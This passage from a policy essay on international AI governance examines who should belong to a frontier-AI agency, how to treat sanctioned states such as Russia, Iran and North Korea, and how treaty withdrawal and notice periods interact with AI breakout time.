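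Suppose a country's position is worth 10 to it before an AI club exists, 4 if the club forms and it stays out, and 7 if it joins. The country will apply without any threat, and the founders can point out that joining left it 3 better off than staying out, but it is still 3 worse off than if nobody had founded the club. Penalties on non-members made Nordhaus's carbon club grow in the same way, so a long list of members would not show that they are glad the club exists.

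Whether Gruber's argument applies to AI depends on what would happen without a club. If the founders mainly withheld chips that other countries can now buy, those countries would lose access they already have. If the club prevented a disaster that would otherwise have reached everyone, the outsiders' position would be worth less than 10 without it. Most proposals would do some of both. Developing countries' present access is also insecure, as the American cutoff of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

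Another reply accepts that outsiders deserve a say but denies that they need a founding seat. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, developed a standard that supports this in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject the consent of states as a sufficient test, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no acceptable alternative to consenting. They also think that requiring a global democracy would rule out every institution that is now possible. In their view, an institution has a right to rule if it meets these conditions:

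- Democratic states continue to consent to it.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.
- It is open enough for outsiders to examine its work and challenge its terms, including its goals and the division of power within it.

A small club could meet this standard, and a universal body would not if it accomplished nothing. But the draft treaty with a council of only the United States and China would struggle to meet it, because Germany, India and Brazil would have to keep consenting to an organization whose rules two other governments could change at will. An allied club would do better on consent but would still have to publish enough for Kenyan or Indonesian experts to criticize it.

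Many governments would reject Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy, which gives special weight to democracies. The G77 insists on respect for every state's sovereignty, and China could reasonably ask why its consent should count for less than Iceland's. If an agency needs China's cooperation, a standard that China won't accept can settle only part of the question of who should belong.

### Rules that favor the states that wrote them

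A government that doesn't care about having a say might still worry about the content of the rules. This objection assumes that drafters look after their own interests and that states that join later cannot easily change the rules. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, warns that these countries could come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data. Countries that export AI have little reason to write a rule about paying for that data.

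The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual example of an unequal bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promised the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations toward disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors measure the nuclear material of states that gave up the bomb, but no inspector checks the nuclear-armed members' promise to pursue disarmament, which has no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no date. In 2016 the court dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan over the duty to negotiate, without ruling on whether the three countries had kept it.

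The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are left to judge the disarmament record of its five nuclear-weapon states at conferences every five years. The conferences decide by consensus, so any of the five can block text that criticizes it. Those of 2015 and 2022 both ended without agreement on a final document. Defenders of the five point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Critics answer that most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and that all five states are modernizing their remaining arsenals.

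The promise to share technology also has a mixed record. Many developing countries have received research reactors, training and medical equipment. But in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which is outside the treaty, from their rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India got much of the trade available to countries that had joined the treaty and accepted those inspections.

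The best defense of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that rules can favor the states that write them and still help everyone else. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbors don't have them either, even though five states kept theirs. A ban on the most dangerous AI training runs could benefit Malawi in the same way, whoever drafted it. This defense is much weaker for rules about who gets chips, whose technical standards apply or where the money goes, because one country's gain is then often another's loss.

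### Rules without consent

The prediction that states will not keep rules they did not help make is easier to test than a claim about fairness. It assumes that taking part makes governments more willing to comply, and that others cannot force them to. The UN advisory body applies this view to future "red lines" for AI, which it thinks will be enforceable only with worldwide support.

The evidence for the prediction is mixed. China's long refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports it, as do the many countries that passed laws to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force and then enforced them poorly. The Council of Europe's AI convention is evidence against it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the convention, but Okolo and Raji report that none had signed it by July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature.

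The founders could reply that a limit on frontier training hardly depends on the consent of most states. A country with no large data centers cannot break the limit, and chip exporters can make it difficult for others to do so. That would give the founders some years to win support. But the reply fails for anything that requires work inside many countries, such as reporting incidents, tracing smuggled chips or stopping criminals who use open-weight models. A government that resents the rules can undermine this work without openly defying them, for example by leaving the reporting office without staff.

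### Testing four remedies

Founders could reserve seats for developing countries while they draft the treaty. If ten governments write the text and each article needs seven votes, developing countries would need four seats to block an article. How the seats are filled also matters. France invited India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea to take part in the discussions at Évian, but the G7's own leaders adopted the declarations. If regional groups at the UN elected the members, the founders could not simply pick friendly governments. Four votes could also delay the treaty, so the founders might want a deadline after which six votes would be enough.

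A guaranteed review would help states that join later, if they have some leverage when it takes place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain several promises, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, and the members then made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The test ban still has not taken effect, and the states without nuclear weapons no longer have an expiry date to bargain with.

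An AI treaty could set an expiry date for the founders' privileges but not for the safety rules. Reserved council seats and vetoes would end after, say, five years unless a majority of all members renewed them. Limits on training would continue unless two-thirds of the members voted to change them. Founders would have a reason to keep their promises, and states that joined later could not weaken the limits by a simple majority. The United States and China would object to losing a veto this way, and might accept only a review of the other founders' seats.

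Shared access to AI meets a more practical need. Guterres called in Geneva for guaranteed access for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. To be firmer than the nuclear treaty's "fullest possible exchange," a promise of access would have to state how much computing time each country receives and allow only the agency to suspend it, for a published reason. Recipients would still depend on the supplier. Sorabh Bajaj, an Indian academic interviewed by Outlook Business about WAICO, advised WAICO's members to demand open-weight models and control of their own data to avoid being locked in to a supplier. Open weights would end that dependence, but a safety agency might be reluctant to release the most capable models.

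Money is the easiest remedy to measure. The UN advisory body estimated that a global fund for AI capacity would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. It also reported that the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development goals, raised $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023 and had received $83,155 from private companies since 2017. An AI fund that relied on voluntary contributions would probably fall far short, so members would need to pay fixed shares, as they do for the agency's staff.

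Even $1 billion, divided equally among the 118 countries, would come to only about $8.5 million each. That would buy roughly 270 Nvidia H100 chips at 2025 prices and leave nothing for electricity or engineers. The same sum could do much more if it were spent on regulators and testing staff. The ozone fund suggests that such help can bring in reluctant states, but neither money nor access gives a government any say in the agency.

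### When every state has a seat

Supporters of a founding club can also question whether universal bodies really give small states a voice. Camelli and de Mooij, who favor a leading role for the UN, acknowledge that its Dialogue could marginalize smaller states if it reproduces existing differences in power. They warn that such states may have to negotiate with AI companies as well as other governments. The UN provided no new regular funding for the Dialogue, and in April the G77 asked for travel support for developing countries, which suggests that some could not afford to attend even though they had the right to.

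Universal agreement can also produce a text with little substance. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with no concrete commitment to regulate AI, Dawn reported. A small state might have more influence as one of four elected members of a group drafting a strict rule than as one of 193 states negotiating a vague one.

Still, a universal body can give small countries influence they rarely get elsewhere. El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue and helped set its agenda, but it would be unlikely to lead a body of AI powers. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favors many overlapping bodies over a single one, on the grounds that they can adapt faster. That suits governments with enough diplomats to follow them all, but a foreign ministry with only one official covering all technology issues would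 probably prefer a single agency.

Delay also hurts the countries left out. Hospitals and banks in poorer countries often have weak defenses against AI-assisted attacks, so they could benefit early from incident warnings and better testing of models. If waiting for every government postponed those services by three years, the states that universal membership is meant to protect might suffer most. The founders could avoid much of this conflict by sending warnings to every country from the first day, member or not, and delaying only the rules that restrict other states until a wider vote.

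## Russia, Iran, North Korea and other sanctioned states

If the agency sent incident warnings to every country, North Korean hackers could use them to exploit flaws that developers had not yet fixed. Software companies usually fix a flaw before they publish the details, and the agency could likewise wait for a fix before sharing them. It is harder to decide whether a hostile state should be a member. As a member, it would have to accept inspectors, but it could also obstruct decisions, learn other members' secrets and ask for technology. If it stayed outside, it would have none of these opportunities, but the rules would not bind it.

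Russia's record in other bodies suggests some of the risks. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers preparing to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia was an OPCW member, but the officers were working from a car parked outside, which a non-member's spies could also have done. Excluding a state therefore takes away its vote but does little to stop it from spying.

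### What each state could do with AI

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three, but it makes no advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed for training, and that its supercomputers date from before the full-scale war in Ukraine. "Halted" may be slightly too strong, since CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites a company's count showing that AI servers still arrived through unofficial imports, though their number has dropped sharply from the thousands.

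In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centers belonging to Sberbank and the technology company Yandex. The sites held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The strikes disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

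Even before the strikes, Russia was far from the frontier. Yandex's Chervonenkis, Russia's most powerful disclosed supercomputer, had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, roughly equivalent to 500 H100s. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would take about two months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take about 80 years. Russia could therefore use that machine to break a very strict limit, but not to build a frontier system.

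Russia might do better with chips in other countries. Sberbank's chief executive went to China in May to discuss that country's best chips, but AsiaOne reports that the talks were inconclusive. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. In Kazakhstan, a bank is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which would probably make a cluster about ten times as powerful as Chervonenkis. Nobody has reported that Russians will use it, and the bank's owner has cut his business ties with Russia. But Kazakhstan's president told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in his country.

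The United States has extended its controls to AI servers that Russian customers rent abroad, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. An AI agency might therefore learn more about Russian AI by checking who rents chips in Kazakhstan than by visiting Yandex. Kazakhstan would have some reason to cooperate. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country wants technology from both the United States and China, so it could lose a lot by helping Russia evade the controls.

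Iran has much less compute. Its Simorgh supercomputer, which opened in 2021, was about a fortieth as fast as Chervonenkis. In 2025 officials showed a prototype of a national AI platform meant to keep working if the country was cut off from the global internet. Foreign companies are unlikely to put billions of dollars of chips in a country that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025 and again in 2026. Misuse is a more immediate concern. Google reported in January 2025 that, of the state-backed hackers it tracked, Iranian groups used its Gemini model the most.

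North Korea has adapted foreign AI methods to its own needs. In June its researchers described a small Korean-language model, based on the design of OpenAI's old GPT-2, that they used to recognize handwriting. State television has since shown a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which accepts only questions about science and technology. Outsiders don't know what model it runs on, but it may not have required much hardware. Kim Min-jung, a South Korean expert quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), said that a few older chips are enough to adapt an open-weight model. Export controls can block chip shipments, but they cannot stop a country from obtaining a finished model as a file.

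North Korea's hackers are its most dangerous AI users. The FBI blames them for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and security experts believe they use AI to research targets and deceive people (Constantin, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, 2026). Binance said the thieves used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool (Yonhap, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). They moved about $6.3 billion in 20 minutes (Sabin, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, 2026).

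At 2025 prices, $6.3 billion would buy about 200,000 H100 chips, so lack of money no longer keeps North Korea from building a large data center. It would still have to launder the money and find someone willing to smuggle that many chips. The chips would also need about 300 megawatts, perhaps a tenth of the country's average electricity output, which would be hard to hide from satellites. A frontier project there, for itself or for someone else, looks very unlikely for now. But Kim Jong Un wants AI in his weapons programs (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*), and Russia agreed in October to more exchanges with North Korea on AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

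### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran is the best test of what inspectors can achieve in a state that resents them. IAEA inspectors have worked there since the 1970s. In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, and in 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran accepted much closer inspection under a 2015 deal that lifted many sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the additional access in 2021. On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks.

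Since the 2025 strikes, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and they have visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. Before the strikes, the IAEA had counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they haven't seen it for a year and a half. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

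The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the halt in full inspections. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were reversing cause and effect and blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again.

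Before 2025, IAEA inspectors gave other governments a far better picture of Iran's nuclear program than they could have had from outside. The inspectors couldn't make Iran stop enriching uranium or protect the country from attack. Other hostile states will have noticed that Iran was bombed at sites it had declared to inspectors, whether or not the inspections helped anyone choose targets.

An AI agency would face the same fear, because it would want a register of large data centers. Russian companies keep information about theirs confidential, and after October's drone strikes Moscow would probably see such a register as a list of targets. India and Pakistan partly solved this problem for their nuclear sites with an agreement signed in 1988. Each promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January, even through several crises. An AI treaty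 could include a similar promise about declared data centers, although a country already under attack might not believe it.

### Taking away votes or membership

When a member breaks the rules, an organization can take away its council seat, vote or membership. Usually only the loss of membership ends the member's duties.

The Council of Europe has tried both suspension and expulsion. Its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017 and got the vote back in 2019 without giving up Crimea. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council expelled Russia. Expulsion was a clear condemnation, but it also meant nobody could take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it did after September 16, 2022.

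The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has taken away members' rights while keeping their duties in force. Russia failed to win a seat on its executive council in 2023, as it had on the International Civil Aviation Organization's council in 2022, but it must still declare its chemical plants and admit OPCW inspectors.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons. It had not declared everything, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. In April 2021, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, which oversees the convention, but Syria still had to meet its duties under the treaty. When rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government inherited those duties, and inspectors were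 visiting suspected sites within months.

An AI agency should follow the OPCW and suspend a member's rights rather than expel it. If it expelled a state for hiding a training run, it would lose the right to inspect the data center it was worried about. The IAEA's Statute similarly lets a two-thirds majority suspend the rights of a state that persistently breaks the rules, but has no clause for expelling one. Suspension only works while the state prefers to stay, and Russia's return to voting in the Council of Europe's assembly in 2019 suggests that an organization short of money may restore a state's rights before the state complies.

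### Sanctions, inspectors' passports and leaks

Even if members agreed to admit a sanctioned state, banks might refuse to handle its dues. Iran lost its vote in the UN General Assembly in January 2022 because it had not paid. It regained its vote after South Korea, with American permission, paid $18 million from Iranian money frozen in Korean banks.

Sending equipment is riskier. In 2012 the US Congress investigated the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, for giving computers to North Korea and Iran as routine technical help. An American bank had blocked a payment for the North Korean shipment. An AI agency would have the same trouble with monitoring devices that contain American parts, even though they are meant to restrain the state that receives them. In December 2022 the US Treasury added exemptions to many of its sanctions programs for the official business of the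 UN and its related organizations. A new agency outside the UN would have to ask for its own exemptions.

The problem would remain even if the agency followed only UN sanctions. Russia can veto any UN sanctions against itself, so it would count as an ordinary member. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered them, but Russia and China deny that the restored sanctions are valid. Members would therefore disagree about which sanctions the agency had to follow.

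States also object to particular inspectors. Iraq expelled the American members of a UN team in 1997, and Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023, reportedly because they were French and German. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on American and Chinese inspectors, but Iran and North Korea are unlikely to welcome Americans. The agency could limit how many inspectors a state may reject and recruit more from countries that both sides tolerate, such as Indonesia or Brazil.

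Iran's complaint about confidentiality is harder to dismiss than its other objections. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran wants assurance that nobody will disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. The Associated Press saw the IAEA's confidential report on Iran the same day the agency sent it to members. An AI agency that gave every government its raw findings could expect similar leaks, which might reveal an American lab's training methods. Only the inspectors should see the details. Member governments need to know whether a data center passed and, if it failed, roughly why.

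### Four designs

| Design | What it needs to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Majority voting, confidential findings, exemptions from sanctions | The state turns training or chips to military use |
| Membership without technology benefits | Another reason to stay, such as a vote or information about rivals | The state leaves because it gets too little |
| Inspection without membership | A separate deal that pays the state for access | The state hides work at sites outside the deal |
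| Exclusion with export controls | Cooperation from every chip supplier and from countries that rent out chips | Smuggling, rented chips or a new supplier |

The IAEA has used the second and third designs. In 2007 its Board cut 22 of Iran's 55 technical aid projects, and Iran stayed. But when the Board suspended most aid to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency within days. Inspectors returned that year under a deal that promised the country fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze at its main plutonium site. They monitored the site until the end of 2002, while North Korea belonged to the NPT but not to the IAEA. The freeze held there, but American officials concluded that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment elsewhere.

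Russia is the best candidate for membership without technology benefits. It has little frontier work to inspect today, but one large sale of Chinese chips could change that, and it would be useful to have the rules in force by then. Russia values its standing as a great power, so it might accept a seat without the benefits. Under majority voting, it could not block decisions. Ukraine and its allies would object to giving Russia a seat, and the founders might have to wait until the war ends to admit it.

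The same design makes sense for Iran in principle, but its government won't let nuclear inspectors into Isfahan, so it is unlikely to let inspectors into a data center. Until that dispute eases, other countries will have to rely on export controls. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and the realistic choice is to exclude it, perhaps with a narrow inspection deal if satellites ever find a large data center there. Full membership is hard to justify for Russia, Iran or North Korea, since training and chips would help the programs that worry the other members most.

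Whether exclusion works depends heavily on China, the only country outside the American-led supply chain that might soon sell advanced AI chips in quantity. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are founders of WAICO, and Iran has signed too. If an American-led club refused all five, they could still turn to WAICO for training and open models. Russia has not so far obtained advanced Chinese chips through WAICO, perhaps because China needs them itself. If China belonged to the agency, the other members could ask it to sell chips only to buyers that accept inspections, and Chinese inspectors might get into places where Americans could not.

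None of the four designs would keep a North Korean hacker from using an open-weight model. Most of the companies that release these models are in the United States and China, so rules on testing models before release would do more to counter this threat than any decision about North Korea's membership in the agency.

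## The right to leave

A member that loses its rights can usually leave, because most treaties allow it. The rules on leaving affect how far governments can rely on one another's promises. They also affect who joins, because a government that fears it could not leave may never ratify.

### What the law allows

The default rules for leaving a treaty are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

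Most modern treaties have an exit clause. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compared the model clauses that international organizations publish for negotiators and found that the most common kind lets a state leave after giving notice, sometimes only once the treaty has been in force for some years. The state rarely has to give reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal only in particular circumstances, but the departing state alone judges whether they exist.

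Article X of the NPT is a typical withdrawal clause. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country." It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what the events were.

Omitting an exit clause from a treaty doesn't stop states from leaving. The UN Charter has no such clause, partly because so many states had quit the League of Nations, but Indonesia still left the UN in 1965. The Soviet Union and eight allies had earlier done the same at the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years, and the organizations agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation. An AI agency could hardly do that for a member that had trained forbidden models while it was out.

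### Whether leaving should be easy

Governments negotiating an AI treaty can't know how dangerous or how valuable the technology will be in five years. Helfer argues that an easy exit helps with this uncertainty, because more states will ratify if they can get out of a bad bargain, and they may also accept stricter rules. A state that other members can outvote especially needs a way out, and exit clauses are more common in organizations that decide by majority than in those that require unanimity.

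If leaving is too easy, members will leave, or threaten to, whenever the rules become inconvenient. States that want to cooperate will invest less in the agreement. Suppose American labs stop frontier training but expect China to leave within a year. They will probably keep their training teams together and their chips ready. Chinese labs will notice and do the same, so both countries could obey the treaty while preparing for its collapse.

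If leaving is very hard, some governments won't join, and one that joins and later finds the rules unbearable may cheat in secret. For an AI agency, secret cheating would be worse than an announced departure, because everyone else would know about the departure.

### How often states leave, and why

States leave treaties regularly but not often. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had lost any members. Older treaties lost members more often, which suggests that many exits were from outdated agreements.

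The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They think most of these were attempts to bargain. A state is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less bargaining power later. A leading AI state whose advantage was shrinking during a halt would fit the second description.

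By one count, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international organizations. In 2018 the United States announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, but it won better postal rates and dropped the plan before the waiting period ended. About half the states that do leave come back. But the United States returned to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, only after about two decades away, and an absence of even two years could ruin an agreement to halt AI development.

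It is less clear whether strong enforcement drives members out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link in their own tests. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cited one study that found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority and another that found no relationship.

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which covers more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals from 1919 to 2019, finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labor or environmental ones. This is only partly reassuring. States tend to leave security treaties when they feel threatened, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty by countries near Russia suggest, and that is also when the other members most need them to stay.

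### How North Korea left

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear activity. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The International Peace Institute (2010) notes that Article X allowed withdrawal with three months' notice, so North Korea's would take effect on June 12.

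The other governments used the time to negotiate. On April 1 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply. On June 11, one day before its withdrawal was to take effect, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States to suspend it.

North Korea was still a party to the treaty, but it allowed inspectors to do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's head reported in December 1993 that this no longer gave any meaningful assurance. North Korea argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994) that its inspection agreement had been effectively suspended since June 12, 1993. The unfinished withdrawal thus gave it an excuse to restrict inspections without leaving the treaty.

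North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 but stayed in the NPT for another eight years. The IAEA's country record, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, describes the departure as a suspension of membership.

On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It said its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately," as quoted by NTI, a nuclear security organization. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

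An AI treaty could easily close this loophole by providing that a suspended notice lapses, so that a state that again decides to leave must restart the notice period from the first day. It should also require full inspections throughout the notice period and any suspension.

### If the United States left

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. They include the UN climate convention and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which was set up to give former weapons scientists civilian work.

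The list of 66 is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful are formal intergovernmental organizations, and that the United States belongs to about 90 of those. It is staying in the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. Washington would presumably want similar privileges in an AI agency, and might be more likely to stay if it got them.

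In September the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, and officials were weighing further exits, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). American policy can also reverse with each election. The United States left UNESCO in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. Presidents have generally withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so a new president could undo years of negotiation with a memorandum.

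An AI agency would not automatically close if the United States left. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless it provides otherwise. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 532 organizations and found that withdrawals in general did not shorten their lives. The loss of founding members raised the risk of collapse, but organizations tended to survive the loss of economically powerful members, often because the organization reformed or the state returned. The United States would be both a founder and the largest economy, so these findings conflict on whether the agency would survive its departure.

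The agency's survival is also a poor measure of its success. If the United States left, the agency might keep its staff and yearly meetings while its rules covered only the 28% of the world's AI compute located elsewhere. China would then have little reason to keep restraining its own labs. Smaller members might leave too, since the departure of a powerful state makes other departures more likely. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed within five years.

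The danger is smaller for an agency that trains regulators or collects incident reports. It could protect itself by capping each member's share of the budget and keeping its headquarters and records outside the leading AI states. The founders of an agency that limits frontier training could make the American and Chinese limits each apply only while the other does. China would then not have to fear being bound alone, though an American exit would free both countries to race.

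### Three months, twelve months and breakout time

Whether a notice period is long enough depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures each task by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Over a notice period of m months, the growth is

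growth = 2^(m/3.6)

| Notice period | Example | Growth in task length | Starting from 27 hours, the best public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | Landmine treaty | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10 times | 272 hours |

During a twelve-month notice period, AI could therefore go from completing tasks that take a person more than three working days to completing tasks that take nearly seven weeks. This assumes that the trend continues and that the departing state advances as fast as today's leading developers. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the same growth might not appear in fields such as biology.

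A state that resumed AI development after a halt could progress more slowly than the recent trend, because its researchers may have found other work, its chips may be old, and the trend has depended on spending that grew every year. It could also progress faster, because it might have stockpiled chips for running existing models, and those models could help with the research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A similar idea that emerged during the halt would be available as soon as the halt ended.

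Breakout time is the time a state that leaves an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbade. For a state with many chips, the training itself could be quick. About 160,000 Nvidia H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in three months. A million could do it in about two weeks, although preparing the data and testing the model would take longer.

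Other governments' time to react equals the part of the notice period in which inspectors still have access, plus the breakout time. A state that needs four months to break out gives the others sixteen months if it accepts inspections throughout a twelve-month notice period, but only four if it expels the inspectors when it announces its departure. A long notice period without inspections would do harm if other governments relied on it and delayed their response.

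An inspected notice period also reduces the temptation to leave. If the United States gave notice and kept its labs idle for a year, China could prepare to restart its own labs on the same day, and neither would gain a head start. The notice period would protect the two governments from each other, but not everyone else from the race that would follow.

### Rules that could make leaving safer

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues has some of the strictest exit rules proposed. Its withdrawal clause opens almost exactly as the NPT's does, allowing a state to leave if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. But the state must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must help the coalition make sure that it can't build dangerous AI afterward. All its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment must be moved out of its territory to places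 the Executive Council approves, or be permanently disabled. After that, it would face the same measures as any other outsider that pursued superintelligence.

These rules might work for a country with one or two data centers. It could ship its chips abroad in a few months, and the other members could refuse to sell it more. The same rules would require the United States to give up most of the world's AI chips, and nobody could force it to. Taiwan would have to dismantle its most important industry. By Helfer's argument, rules this harsh could also keep such governments from joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

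They also suggest stronger methods that they left out of the draft. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could put important data centers in third countries. An expiring license would be easier to use than a rule about returning chips, since nobody would have to enter the departing state. But a government would hesitate to run its hospitals or its army on chips that a rival could turn off, and a determined state might find a way around these controls.

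Inspections could outlast membership if they were tied to the chips. North Korea was able to argue that its inspection agreement depended on the NPT, which had required it. Some older IAEA agreements instead cover particular reactors or materials, and continue for as long as those items are in use. Chip exporters could require buyers to accept inspectors for the life of the chips, under a separate agreement that would survive withdrawal from the treaty. This would not cover chips that a country makes itself, so it would do little to restrain China if its chip industry caught up.

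Another option is to make the exit date depend on an event. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until peace returns and it has released its prisoners. An AI treaty could keep a departing member bound until inspectors had accounted for its large chip clusters. A member that ignored this would be in open breach, and other governments would have a clearer case for acting against it.

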